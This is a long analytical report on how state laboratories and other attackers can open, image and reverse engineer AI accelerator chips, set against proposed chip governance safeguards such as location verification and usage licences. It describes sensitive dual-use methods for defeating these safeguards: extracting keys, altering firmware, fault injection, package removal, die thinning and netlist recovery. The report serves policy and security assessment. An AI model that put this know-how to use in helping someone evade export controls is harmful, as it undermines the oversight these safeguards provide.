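# Invasive Chip Reverse Engineering by State Laboratories: Methods, Costs and the Security of AI Accelerators

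## What an attacker wants from a chip, and what AI chip safeguards protect

Invasive chip reverse engineering means opening a finished integrated circuit, imaging its parts, probing it while it runs and sometimes altering it. Chipmakers do this to find faults in their own products, and companies in patent disputes pay for it to learn what a competitor has built. Pirates and intelligence services do it for other reasons.

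Invasive chip reverse engineering now matters to AI policy because governments and chip companies want to build safeguards into AI accelerators, the processors used to train and run AI models. These could include location checks or expiring licences. But anyone who buys or steals an accelerator also has physical access to its safeguards. Whether the safeguards keep working depends on what the holder can do to the chip, how much that costs, and how much more a state laboratory can do than a criminal or hobbyist.

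### The parts of a chip

A buyer handles the package, the enclosure that protects the silicon and connects it to the circuit board. The die inside is the piece of silicon that carries the circuit. In a large accelerator, the main die is about the size of a postage stamp and shares its package with other dies, mostly stacks of memory.

A current accelerator has tens of billions of transistors, the switches that do the computing, in a thin layer at one face of the die. The manufacturer lays a dozen or more layers of metal wiring over them, separated by insulation. The wiring joins transistors into gates, small groups that each compute one logical function, and joins gates into circuits. The finest wires lie closest to the transistors, so someone looking down at the top of the stack sees mostly broad power lines.

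The die contains several kinds of memory, which differ in what they offer an attacker. Working memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Read-only memory holds code fixed at the factory, typically the first instructions the chip runs. A small block of one-time-programmable cells holds data that must differ from chip to chip and survive without power, such as serial numbers, settings and cryptographic keys. Some of these cells are antifuses, which store a bit by breaking down a thin insulator. To someone trying to defeat a safeguard, the few thousand bits in this block can be more useful than all the chip's arithmetic circuits.

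### Aims and methods

An attacker may want to read a secret, change what the chip does, or understand how it works. *Hardware Security of Semiconductor Chips* (Skorobogatov, 2011) gives examples of all three on chips far simpler than an AI accelerator.

The secret in one of them is an eight-byte password on a microcontroller, a complete small computer on a single die. The chip checks the password one byte at a time and draws a visibly different current when a byte is right. So the attacker tries all 256 possible values of the first byte, keeps the one that changes the current, and moves on to the next byte. This takes 8 × 256 = 2,048 attempts and less than ten minutes. Blind guessing could need 256⁸ attempts, about 18 billion billion.

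An attacker may want to change a chip's behaviour. In an old Motorola microcontroller, the start-up program reads a security fuse, a stored setting that decides whether outsiders may read the memory. Briefly disturbing the supply voltage corrupts that reading, which can make the program allow access even though the attacker has learned no key or password. Engineers call this fault injection.

An attacker may want to understand the chip's design. In some older chips, the factory wrote the program into the silicon by forming or leaving out a transistor for each bit, so an attacker who strips off the upper metal can photograph the program and read it. Recovering the logic is much more work, since the attacker must trace the wires through every layer and write out a netlist, the list of gates and the connections between them. In 2011 Skorobogatov called reverse engineering "very challenging"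 for chips with millions of gates. An accelerator has billions, although an attacker who is after a safeguard may need only the part of the die that holds the security logic. Even then, the netlist is useful mainly for showing where to read or what to change on the chip.

Skorobogatov sorts attacks into three classes by how deep the attacker goes into the chip, which is separate from the attacker's aim. The password and the voltage trick both leave the package shut. His list of instruments includes the scanning electron microscope (SEM), which images features too small for a light microscope to resolve, and the focused ion beam (FIB), which cuts and deposits material at nanometre scale.

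| Class | What the attacker touches | Cost and typical tools | Evidence left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-invasive | Pins, power supply and stray emissions; the package stays shut | Low: oscilloscope, signal generator, ordinary computer | Normally none |
| Semi-invasive | The attacker exposes the die but leaves its circuits intact | Moderate: also a simple chemistry bench, lasers, special microscopes | An opened package |
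| Invasive | The attacker contacts, cuts or removes parts of the die | High: also a probing station, SEM and FIB | Visible damage, or a dead chip |

Invasive attacks are expensive, but he describes their capabilities to extract information as almost unlimited. Semi-invasive attacks are cheaper and easier to repeat.

The last column matters less for an accelerator than for a bank card. Tamper evidence is only useful if somebody who cares inspects the chip afterwards, and a smuggled accelerator may never go back to its maker. The attacker does still need spare chips, because a laboratory may ruin several while learning to open one.

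### What the safeguards rest on

A governance feature is a function on an AI chip that reports or limits how the chip is used. The main ones are location verification, usage licences, off-switches and signed usage reports. Each relies on a different mix of a secret key, unaltered firmware (the low-level software a chip loads when it starts) and an unaltered circuit, so the attack needed to defeat it also differs.

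"Ping"-based location verification times a chip's reply to a server at a known place, called a landmark. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a private key that no other chip has and returns it. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives a time *t* after the server sends the number, whatever signed it is within *ct*/2 of the server, where *c* is the speed of light. Singapore and Shenzhen are about 2,600 km apart, so a chip in Shenzhen needs at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, and longer over real cables.

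The chip's holder can delay its answer to a location check, which makes the chip look farther away than it is, but cannot speed it up. However, if someone copies the private key from a smuggled chip to an ordinary computer in Singapore, that computer can send the answers on time. The check therefore locates the key, and it locates the chip only as long as the key cannot leave it. Firmware also matters, because altered firmware might sign numbers on request for somebody else or reveal the key.

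A similar system is already in use. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI accelerators, announced that it would require a tool called Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning the newer companies that rent out AI computing. Customers use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits, and it covers more than 100,000 chips. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool estimates location from communications latency and from server telemetry, the data a server reports about itself. Telemetry is weaker evidence than latency if the customer controls the server.

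A usage licence is a signed permission that expires on a set date or after a set amount of computing. The chip works normally while it holds a valid licence, and slows or stops when the licence runs out. The chip needs only the issuer's public key to check a licence, and that key need not be secret. The private key that signs licences never leaves the issuer, so an attacker who reads out every bit of the chip's memory still cannot forge one. The attacker has to alter the chip's operation instead, by changing the stored public key, the clock or counter that measures the term, or the result of the licence check.

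One kind of off-switch relies on the issuer sending the chip a signed order to stop, but the order never arrives if the holder disconnects the chip from the network. A sturdier design makes the chip stop unless it keeps receiving fresh permission. This is in effect a short-term licence, and it fails in the same ways as other licences.

A chip that issues signed usage reports counts something, such as its hours of operation or the number of other chips it exchanges data with, and signs the total. An attacker who has the signing key can forge any report, and one who has altered the firmware or the counter can get the chip to sign a false total.

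Much of this protection depends on firmware, which in turn depends on the circuit. Secure boot, a start-up check that lets a chip run only software signed by an approved party, is meant to keep out altered firmware. Its first steps are stored in read-only memory and one-time-programmable cells, where an attacker cannot rewrite them using software alone. An attacker with a laser or a focused ion beam (FIB) may be able to get past them, so the firmware's security also depends on what laboratory equipment the attacker has.

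The damage from a successful attack also depends on whether other chips share the secret or flaw the attacker found. If every chip has its own key, extracting one key compromises only that chip, and the attacker must repeat the work for the next. A mistake in start-up code that all the chips share could let an attacker compromise every one of them, possibly with much cheaper equipment than it took to find the mistake.

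### The holder as adversary

Most chip security assumes an owner who wants it to work. The owner of a stolen phone, for example, wants its security to hold, as does the manufacturer. Satellite television, which Skorobogatov lists among the targets for theft of service, was an early exception because the subscriber had the access card at home and stood to gain from breaking it. Accelerators under export control are much more like the television card than the phone, since a company that smuggles one has no reason to protect its location check. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive told senators on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

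An attacker who has physical possession of a chip doesn't face the guards and time limits that would protect it in somebody else's building. They can disconnect it from the network, run it under conditions its designers never intended, repeat an experiment thousands of times and buy another chip when this one fails. But accelerators age quickly, so a successful attack is worth less the longer it takes, and a lock that holds for four years has probably provided most of the protection it was meant to.

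Attackers who have the chip differ in their motives and resources. A hobbyist works alone or in a small group, for curiosity or reputation, with second-hand, borrowed or rented equipment. A criminal works for money and gives up when the attack costs more than it earns. A state laboratory can spend more on a chip than the chip is worth, keep specialists on one target for years and perhaps get help from its country's chip industry or spies.

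### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would make some of these features compulsory on exported accelerators. In early December 2026 it was close to passage but not yet law. Congressional leaders planned to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, together with two other measures on chip sales and chipmaking equipment. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) had reported the plan in July, along with the Chinese embassy's protest. On 4 December, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed, and that the text of the defence package could appear within days. Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026),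 wrote, a little more cautiously, that Scott had "signaled his support".

Until that text is published, only drafts indicate which mechanisms will be permitted, and those drafts have become less strict. The U.S. Senate bill introduced in 2025 gave the Department of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on the chips it covered. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, yet Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled Nvidia staff telling him privately "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The dispute was about whether anyone could build the mechanism, not whether it would withstand an attack by a chip holder with a laboratory.

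The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version in March, by 42 votes to 0 in the record of The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). In June the Michigan congressman Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a detailed text for the House defence bill. It would let Commerce choose among:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
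- periodic attestations, by a US-headquartered company or another entity that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- ping-based location checks through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- other mechanisms, or combinations, that can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The same text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (a lock that disables a chip outside a permitted area) or any location check that needs new hardware. This is a rule for interpreting the law and does not ban these measures, so Commerce might still ask for them. The text's requirements would apply only to exported data-centre products.

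Under rules like these, an accelerator that fails its location check keeps working. Commerce could require someone to report the failure, and any signs of tampering, to its export-control bureau, but a smuggler who does not mind discovery could skip the physical attack. An attack becomes worth paying for if the holder wants the chip to keep appearing to be in Singapore, perhaps to keep a supplier out of trouble, or if a later rule adds a lock that disables chips that fail the check.

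Audits protect against a different set of tricks, and are the only mechanism named in the draft that could put an inspector in front of an opened package. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, which leaves the holder time to move incriminating objects out of the building. The objection seems right, and applies to laboratory samples as much as to missing servers.

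Stronger mechanisms would come later, if at all. Huizenga's text gives Commerce a year to issue its first rule and two years to assess possible enhancements, then up to two more years to require them. If the law took effect in December 2026, the first enhancements might not be binding until the end of 2030. The assessment must estimate the cost of tampering with the chips, or otherwise getting around the mechanisms, at scale, which means estimating the cost for later chips as well as the first.

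## Obtaining samples and opening the package

Before opening a package, an attacker has to decide whether the die must still work afterwards. Microprobing, circuit edits and fault injection need a working chip, but imaging and some ways of reading read-only memory and antifuses don't.

An attacker who only wants to learn the design can use any copy of the chip, even a broken one, since every copy has the same circuit. However, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, that analysts often start by sacrificing one sample, cutting down through the die to learn each layer's thickness and material. Removing the layers one at a time then destroys at least one more. Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues (2019) also warn in *Hardware Reverse Engineering* that a single scratch from laboratory dust can ruin a sample.

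Destroying a chip to read its key is much less attractive when each chip has a different key. A smuggler who destroys an accelerator to read its private key can answer its location checks, but no longer has a working accelerator to hide. Destructive reading is worthwhile if many chips share the secret, or if the attacker learns a less damaging method to use on the next chip. Otherwise, the attacker has to open each accelerator and keep it working.

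ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), the EU cybersecurity agency's guidance for certifying secure chips, lists reasons why an attack may need several samples: it may work only some of the time, destroy chips, or require combining information from several copies. If each attempt leaves a working die with probability *p*, getting one takes 1/*p* chips on average, and the chance of at least one success with *n* chips is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Five chips give a 97% chance of a working die if *p* is 0.5, but if *p* is 0.2, it takes eleven chips to pass 90%. In practice, *p* starts low and rises as the operator gains experience with the package.

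### Removing the package

Like an attacker who needs a live chip, a laboratory that tests electronics against radiation must expose the die and then run it. The European Space Agency's *Decapsulation of Plastic Encapsulated Semiconductor Devices* (2014) aims for a clean die that still works electrically, with its connecting wires undamaged, and calls for an X-ray before anyone cuts. Fraunhofer INT's *New possibilities for opening electronic components* explains that the German institute bought an X-ray machine because the inside of a package often differed from what staff expected, and they would destroy a number of components before finding a method that left one intact.

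Hot acid dissolves the plastic of an ordinary package, often in less than a minute, and suits large batches. Fyrbiak and colleagues explain that analysts usually choose acid because a seal layer protects the front of the die. The fine wires between the die and the package are more vulnerable. Gold wires normally survive, but manufacturers have been switching to copper and silver, which corrode. Fraunhofer INT also finds that some automotive packages are so resistant that acid cannot open them without ruining the die.

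Plasma, a reactive gas, removes the plastic more gently but more slowly. The European Space Agency says this typically takes 5 to 15 hours. *Fast Etching of Molding Compound by an Ar/O2/CF4 Plasma* (2012) describes a newer microwave machine that cleared the plastic above a die in six minutes, but on a very small package. Fraunhofer INT still needs several hours with the oxygen-only machine it bought in 2023. Oxygen plasma does not etch silicon or metal, but plasma containing fluorine can damage the die.

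Grinding and milling remove bulk plastic, metal lids and heat sinks, and lasers can burn plastic off quickly. The University of Florida's *Lecture 8 sample prep* (2021) classes both grinding and laser ablation as non-selective, meaning they remove whatever is in their path. A mill that goes too deep cuts wires or cracks the die, and a laser that goes too deep scorches it. Operators therefore tend to stop short and finish with a gentler method. *Teardown and feasibility study of IronKey* (2021), which examines an encrypted USB drive sealed in epoxy, recommends using coarse tools for the bulk, then heat or chemicals near the parts that matter.

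Obtaining samples and opening the package do not require a state budget. ENISA classes acid benches, plasma machines and precision mills as "specialized" equipment, which costs between €10,000 and €200,000 to buy. Some laser equipment is in the next, more expensive class.

### Front-side and back-side access

The front of a die is the face with the transistors and metal wiring. The back is bare silicon, usually several hundred micrometres thick, which supports the circuit and does no computing.

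In many cheap chips the die lies face up, and thin wires run from its edges to the package. Opening the top of the package exposes the front of the die, and the chip can keep running as long as those wires stay intact. High-performance chips instead use flip-chip mounting, in which the manufacturer turns the die face down and joins it to the package through a dense array of solder bumps across its whole face. This makes the connections shorter and leaves room for far more of them. An attacker who opens the top of such a package sees the back of the silicon, and must pull the die off the bumps that supply its power and signals to reach the front. This matters little for imaging, but it usually prevents the attacker from attacking the running chip from the front, unless they can rebuild thousands of connections some other way.

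The back of the chip has advantages for an attacker because no metal wiring is in the way and designers have traditionally put protective meshes on the front. Silicon also lets infrared light through, so an infrared laser can reach the transistors from behind with little or no thinning. Attacks that need physical contact require much more thinning, and working chips start to fail at this stage.

How far a laboratory can thin a die depends on the chip. *Measurement and Simulation of the Magnetic Fields from a 555 Timer* (2021) reports thinning a very simple chip from the back to 20–30 micrometres, the thinnest at which it still worked. *In-Situ Thickness Measurement of Die Silicon Using Voltage Imaging for Hardware Assurance* (2023) reports that machines thin the die to about 0.5–1.5 micrometres so that the transistor layer can be imaged from the back.

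Stress from the package bends dies, which makes them harder to mill evenly. Fraunhofer INT reports that milling a curved die flat can leave thickness differences of several tens of micrometres. On a die thinned to 25 micrometres, an error of that size would cut through the circuit. The institute's milling machine therefore measures the curvature at nine points and follows it.

A larger die makes the problem worse, because for a given curvature the height of the bow grows with the square of the width. A die 28 mm across bows 16 times as much as one 7 mm across, which makes an accelerator's size a serious obstacle for an attacker who wants the whole die. But an attacker who knows where to find a small security block doesn't have to thin the whole die. Across a window 2 mm wide, the same curvature produces about 1/200 of the full bow once the operator has levelled that spot, so the size of the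 die matters much less.

### The package of an AI accelerator

Nvidia's B200 has two compute dies of about 800 mm² each and 192 GB of stacked memory, according to Epoch AI's *B200 cost breakdown*. In accelerators of this type, the compute dies and memory stacks sit side by side on a shared base, which carries thousands of fine connections between them. A metal lid or a cooling plate covers the top.

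The lid is a minor obstacle. Karadağ and colleagues describe milling as a way to remove a lid that covers several dies, and PC enthusiasts take the lids off desktop processors to cool them better. The compute dies are flip-chips, so their backs are directly under the lid. An attacker who wants only images does not need to preserve the memory, the base, the cooling or the rest of the package.

An attacker who needs a working chip has to leave most of the assembly alone. Epoch AI notes that when a package fails its factory test, the manufacturer cannot recover the compute dies or memory stacks inside. An attacker is therefore unlikely to be able to move a live compute die to a more convenient package. Acid is also a poor choice for opening the package. 3D InCites' *Artifact-Free Decapsulation of 2.5D and 3D Advanced Packages* (2021) explains that acid damages the tiny bumps and the laminate,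 and shows oxygen plasma clearing the plastic from around memory stacks without that damage. However, a sales engineer at the company that makes the plasma machine wrote the article, and the memory example shows clean structures but doesn't show that an accelerator still runs afterwards.

Cooling is the other difficulty. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* estimates about 800 watts for one of Nvidia's single-die accelerators and doubts that such chips can exceed 1 watt per square millimetre. Even 1 watt per square millimetre is more than ten times the heat a kitchen hotplate gives off per unit of area. The heat normally leaves through the back of the die, where the attacker wants to work, and thinned silicon spreads it less well. Radiation testers have cooled smaller processors through the circuit board or through a transparent, heat-conducting window.

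An attacker could probably run the chip at a fraction of its rated load, though, because start-up checks and key handling use a small part of the die and leave the arithmetic circuits idle. The stacked memory may not matter during start-up if the first code runs from memory on the compute die. Cooling is a much bigger problem for an attacker who has to watch or disturb the chip during heavy computation.

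Ordinary laboratories already thin mid-sized flip-chips for live tests. For one NASA radiation test, Wyrwas used a processor in a 24 mm package that a commercial laboratory had thinned to about 100 micrometres. For another, Wyrwas took a graphics processor from a batch of Dell computers, had 225 micrometres of silicon removed, and kept a second intact for comparison. These tests suggest that shallow back-side access is routine commercial work, but both chips are much smaller and run much cooler than an accelerator, and neither had to be thinned to the last few tens of micrometres.

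### Three levels of package-preparation effort

ENISA's guidance sorts packages by how hard they are to prepare for an attack. It takes the package into account only if the vendor has included it in the product under evaluation.

| Effort | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Standard chemical or mechanical methods, or simple rewiring, are enough | Most smart cards; standard plastic packages; flip-chips approached from the back |
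| Medium | Special construction creates a fairly high risk of killing the chip | Stacked packages with a glued board between them; a passive mesh or obstructive wiring; resin that needs its own chemistry |
| High | Several kinds of expert and rare, purpose-built tools | Chips joined face to face that depend on each other to run; a mesh that the chip monitors for damage; some ceramic-based fillings |

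The guidance doesn't rate AI accelerators. Its examples suggest that reaching the back of a compute die that stays on its base would take low effort, or medium effort if the attacker has to thin the die deeply and keep it running. Reaching the front of a running die would take high effort, because the attacker would have to separate the die from its base and then reconnect it.

Even the top level adds little to the total difficulty. ENISA scores the same simple laser attack on three packages, giving points for time, skill, equipment and other factors. The attack scores 18 points on a bare die, 21 in a stacked package and 24 in a pair of chips glued together. The package therefore adds at most six points, four of them for repeating the attack on another device. An accelerator's package can't make up for weak security on the die.

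### What a spoiled sample costs

A simple microcontroller costs about a dollar, so a hobbyist can ruin fifty while learning to open one and lose only about $50. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* puts the price of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators at about $55,000 each. It puts the 72 B300 accelerators in a rack of the previous generation at about $2.5 million, or roughly $35,000 each.

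These are outside estimates. Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* attributes an estimate of $7.8 million per Rubin rack to Morgan Stanley and reports a higher one from Bernstein. PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* adds that the figures represent what cloud companies pay, not what Nvidia spends. The figures also list memory separately, at over $2 million per rack. Some of that memory serves other processors, so a Rubin accelerator with its memory stacks probably costs between $55,000 and $85,000, though a smuggler may well pay more.

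| Samples spoiled | Microcontroller at $1 | B300 at $35,000 | Rubin at $55,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $35,000 | $55,000 |
| 10 | $10 | $350,000 | $550,000 |
| 30 | $30 | $1.05 million | $1.65 million |
| 100 | $100 | $3.5 million | $5.5 million |

ENISA's scale largely fails to reflect this difference. An attack that uses fewer than ten samples gets no points, which makes sense for smart cards, but nine Rubin accelerators cost about half a million dollars. That is more than twice the price at which ENISA puts equipment in its most expensive class. For a hobbyist or a small criminal group, the cost of the samples alone could end the project.

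An attacker can save money by imaging dead accelerators and practising on cheaper chips with similar packages. Buying a single accelerator may be difficult because, as Epoch AI notes, most of Nvidia's revenue from the B200's generation comes from complete boards and trays. A board does include the power supply and connections needed to run the chip.

For a smuggler with a large stock, the samples are a minor expense. If the smuggler holds 1,000 Rubin accelerators worth about $55 million, ruining ten to develop an attack costs 1% of that. The loss remains small if the attack then works through software on the other 990. If every accelerator has to be opened and one in ten is ruined, the smuggler loses another 99 chips, worth about $5.4 million, and also has to pay for 990 careful openings.

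## Removing layers, imaging them and recovering the circuit

An attacker who wants to learn a chip's design photographs each layer of the die before removing it. The photographs yield a netlist, and an analyst then has to work out what its gates do.

In *CRESS*, a scoring system for attacks that rely on reverse engineering, Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) call these two halves physical and functional. The physical half follows a fixed order, while the functional half is exploratory and depends on what the analyst is looking for.

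### From silicon to netlist

Karadağ and colleagues divide the physical work into five stages.

| Stage | Input | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample preparation | Packaged chip | Bare die with one flat layer exposed at a time | Residue in one spot, eroded wires in another |
| Imaging | Exposed layer | Overlapping image tiles | Dust, blur, poor contrast, glare from electric charge |
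| Stitching and stacking | Tiles | One mosaic per layer, aligned with its neighbours | A seam that joins or breaks wires |
| Recognition | Aligned mosaics | Map of wires, gates and vias (the vertical links between layers) | Close wires merged, thin wires broken, similar gates confused |
| Netlist extraction | Map | List of gates and connections | Missing or false connections |

Laboratories remove layers by polishing the surface, etching it with chemicals, or bombarding it with ions or plasma. They often combine these methods because metal and insulation wear away differently. The operator must keep the surface flat and stop before cutting into the next layer. The lowest metal layers can be tens of nanometres thick. On a die 28 mm across, a layer 50 nm thick has the proportions of a sheet of paper 56 metres wide. Wallat, Albartus and colleagues (2019) add in *Highway to HAL* that the edges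 of the die tend to wear away too fast and that mechanical stress can warp the layers.

A scanning electron microscope (SEM) sweeps a beam across the surface and records the electrons that come back from each point. One type of detector separates metal from insulation well, and another shows the fine relief of the transistor gates. The microscope can image only a small area at a time, so it captures each layer as a grid of tiles. Hepp and colleagues mention up to 1,000 images per layer. If 1,000 tiles cover one square millimetre at 5 nm per pixel, each tile is about 6,300 pixels square, and an 800 mm² die would need 800,000 tiles per layer.

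Software lines up neighbouring tiles by their overlap. Small alignment errors can add up across a large mosaic, so better programs adjust many tiles together. They then warp each layer to fit the ones above and below it. If two wires run 20 nm apart, a misalignment of four or five pixels at a seam is enough to falsely connect them.

Gates are easier to recognise because designers build digital logic from standard cells, a library of ready-made gates that each appear many times on the die. Fyrbiak and colleagues explain that an analyst works out each type of cell by hand once, and software then finds the other copies. To find wires, older programs separate bright metal from dark insulation, while newer ones use neural networks trained on labelled images. The last program traces each wire through its vias from cell to cell and records the connections.

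### How an error spreads

Suppose a speck of dust settles on a layer before imaging and hides 100 nm of one wire. The stitched mosaic looks fine, but the recognition program records two short wires instead of one long one. The netlist then contains a gate with an unconnected input, and the analyst can't tell whether the designer left the input unused, the polishing destroyed a wire, or the software missed something. If the wire carried the result of a signature check, the analyst may not see that the check controls anything.

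Tests on chips whose design is already known give some idea of how often such problems arise. A study announced by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2022) compared SEM images of four chips with their original layouts to see whether examiners could find small changes that colleagues had made to the layouts. Electronics For You reports that the examiners found every change on the 90, 65 and 40 nm chips, with about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells. On the 28 nm chip, a single impurity could obscure a whole row of cells.

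This is roughly one false alarm per 3,000 cells. At that rate, a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms. An analyst who spent a minute on each would need about three working years to check them. An attacker's task is harder, because the examiners had the correct layout to compare against.

Even a clean, well-polished sample can produce errors, because some standard cells look alike. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), which uses the same published images, finds that some are similar enough for a saboteur to swap one for another with little risk that SEM inspection would reveal it. Imaging the dopants, the impurities that set how a transistor behaves, might distinguish these cells. But according to the paper, high-quality dopant imaging would probably be costly and difficult across a whole die.

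### Why people still correct the results by hand

Karadağ and colleagues consider fully automatic recognition unrealistic. Neural networks need many images labelled by hand, which takes a long time, and a network trained on one chip often does badly on the next. Wires differ in shape and material between chips, and even two images of the same layer differ in brightness and noise.

The usual measures of accuracy can also mislead, because a program may label 99.9% of pixels correctly and still draw a thin false bridge between two wires, which changes the circuit. Lippmann, Werner and colleagues, in a project with the chipmaker Infineon, measured the error directly by comparing their recovered layout with the original. Attackers rarely have the original, so they have to look for connections that make no electrical sense, such as two gates driving the same wire, and then recheck the images or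 examine a second sample.

Outsiders have trouble judging how good the published methods are. In a March 2026 survey of 187 papers, Karadağ and colleagues found 30 published artifacts (software, images or other research materials) and could reproduce the key results of only seven papers. All 20 available tools ran, although 14 needed some repair or adjustment. Most failures to reproduce results came from missing images, netlists or scoring programs.

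The low figure is therefore mainly evidence about publishing habits. It doesn't show that the other methods fail, and it is even weaker evidence about unpublished ones. Public artifacts came with 10% of papers with defence funding or affiliations and 7% of those with industry affiliations, compared with 19% of the rest, so the best-equipped laboratories probably reveal the least about what they can do.

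### Finding functions in a netlist

A recovered netlist has no names, comments or module boundaries. Analysts usually start by dividing it into smaller groups of gates. Gates in the same module tend to sit near one another and share many connections. Storage cells that load on the same control signal probably belong together, so a group of 32 may hold a single 32-bit number.

Software can then compare each group with a library of known circuits, such as adders, counters and ciphers. If a group looks like an adder, a logic solver can check whether it gives the same output as the library's adder for every possible input. Ciphers are useful landmarks for someone looking for a safeguard because they have a distinctive, repetitive structure.

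The control logic decides what happens next. Designers often build it as a state machine, a circuit that moves through a set of states such as "wait", "check the signature" and "run". The next state depends on the current one, so wires must lead from the storage cells that hold the state, through gates, and back to those cells. HAL, the open-source program that Wallat and colleagues describe, treats the netlist as a graph and looks for sets of gates in which a signal can travel from any gate to any other. HAL can then work out which states the machine can reach.

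This gets difficult quickly because a machine with *n* storage bits has up to 2ⁿ states, which is about a thousand for 10 bits and a trillion for 40. Karadağ and colleagues also point out that in real designs the control logic and the data circuits often form one very large loop, so finding loops doesn't isolate the state machine. Most algorithms are also designed for a netlist without errors, and one missing wire can break the loop they search for.

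Wallat and colleagues used HAL against HARPOON, a lock that adds extra states to a circuit's start-up. The circuit reaches normal operation only if it receives a secret sequence of inputs. The researchers recovered the map of states and read the sequence from it. They also changed the starting state so that the circuit skipped the lock.

The target was the netlist of an FPGA, a chip that lets its user load a new circuit, which makes such a change easy. On an accelerator, the attacker would have to alter the silicon or disturb it while it runs. Reading the secret sequence, however, requires no alteration. A lock that relies on nobody understanding the circuit fails once somebody has the netlist, but a licence check based on digital signatures still works because the private key is not in the circuit.

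The last step is to understand what the recovered parts do together, and researchers have automated very little of it. An analyst who finds a 256-bit register, for example, still has to work out that it holds the public key for licences.

### The Intel 80386 and an RFID cipher

Blythe, Fraboni and colleagues published an early automated method in 1993, in *Layout Reconstruction of Complex Silicon Chips*. Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn reported three years later that the system had reverse engineered the Intel 80386, a processor with about 275,000 transistors, in two weeks. That presumably excludes the time spent building the system. They also reported that it usually needed about six copies of a chip to produce a correct result.

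The 80386 was a leading commercial processor when Intel introduced it in 1985, so recovering a whole chip was once practical for a well-equipped university. Recovering its 275,000 transistors in two weeks works out to about 20,000 a day. At that rate, 50 billion transistors would take roughly 7,000 years. Faster microscopes and software have eliminated much of that time, but the part of the work done by people has shrunk more slowly.

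Nohl, Evans and colleagues chose a much smaller target in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* (2008): the Mifare Classic, a contactless chip used in many transit cards and door passes. Its maker kept the cipher secret. The team polished the chips down, photographed the layers through an ordinary light microscope and built a library of the cells by hand. They then used software to find the other copies of each cell.

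They looked for features that a cipher was likely to have, such as a long register and many XOR gates (which output 1 when their two inputs differ), and reconstructed the circuit around them instead of tracing the entire chip. They also studied the messages between tag and reader to work out the rest of the protocol. The cipher had a 48-bit key and several design flaws, and an attacker with precomputed tables could find any tag's key in seconds. The team had to open only a few tags, but every tag of that design had the same weakness, and attackers could exploit it without a laboratory.

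### How long imaging takes

The beam time for imaging is

time = area × number of layers ÷ (pixel size² × pixels per second).

At 5 nm per pixel, an image of one square millimetre contains 40 billion pixels. Fifteen layers make 600 billion, which a microscope recording 20 million pixels a second would capture in 30,000 seconds, or about 8 hours. At that rate, an 800 mm² die, about the size of one compute die in Nvidia's B200, would take one microscope 278 days.

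Twenty million pixels a second is a reasonable peak rate for a single beam. *Multiple-Beam Scanning Electron Microscopy* uses this rate to estimate how long a conventional microscope would take, and a 2015 presentation by the German microscope maker ZEISS gives 1,220 million pixels a second for a 61-beam instrument, or 20 million per beam. Scanning faster doesn't help much. *High-Throughput SEM via Multi-Beam SEM*, by Michael, Nakakura and colleagues, explains that the detector and scanning electronics have their own limits, and that a beam that spends less time on each pixel produces a noisier image.

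Fifteen layers is optimistic, however. In *A Sample Preparation Workflow for Delayering*, Patel, Baur and colleagues (2021) worked on a 45 nm block with 24 layers to image: 11 metal, 10 via, two polysilicon and one active silicon. With that many layers, the estimate for the large die rises to 444 days.

The microscope also has to move the sample, refocus and repeat bad images. If tiles overlap by 10% in each direction, the pixel count rises by 23%. If moving, refocusing and repeating images add another 50%, which is a guess, the total is about 1.85 times the beam time. A square millimetre then takes about a day, and the large die more than two years.

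Multi-beam microscopes are much faster. ZEISS's *Speed revolution* states that a 91-beam model images a square centimetre at 3.5 nm per pixel in about six hours. That is 380 million pixels a second, or about 4 million per beam, which is far below the peak rate and probably closer to what a user would get. *A 331-Beam Scanning Electron Microscope* (Nickell and Zeidler, 2019) reports recording 1.7 billion pixels in 0.6 seconds from a graphics processor with its upper layers removed.

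| Microscope | Pixels per second | 1 mm², 24 layers | 800 mm², 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One beam, peak rate | 20 million | 13 hours | 444 days |
| One beam, with overheads | 11 million | 1 day | 2.3 years |
| 91 beams, from the maker's six-hour figure | 380 million | 42 minutes | 24 days |
| 331 beams, while recording | 2.8 billion | 6 minutes | 3 days |

The last row leaves out the time between images. Covering the large die would take about 450,000 fields of view, so even one second to move to each new position would add five days. Imaging would still take a week or two rather than two years.

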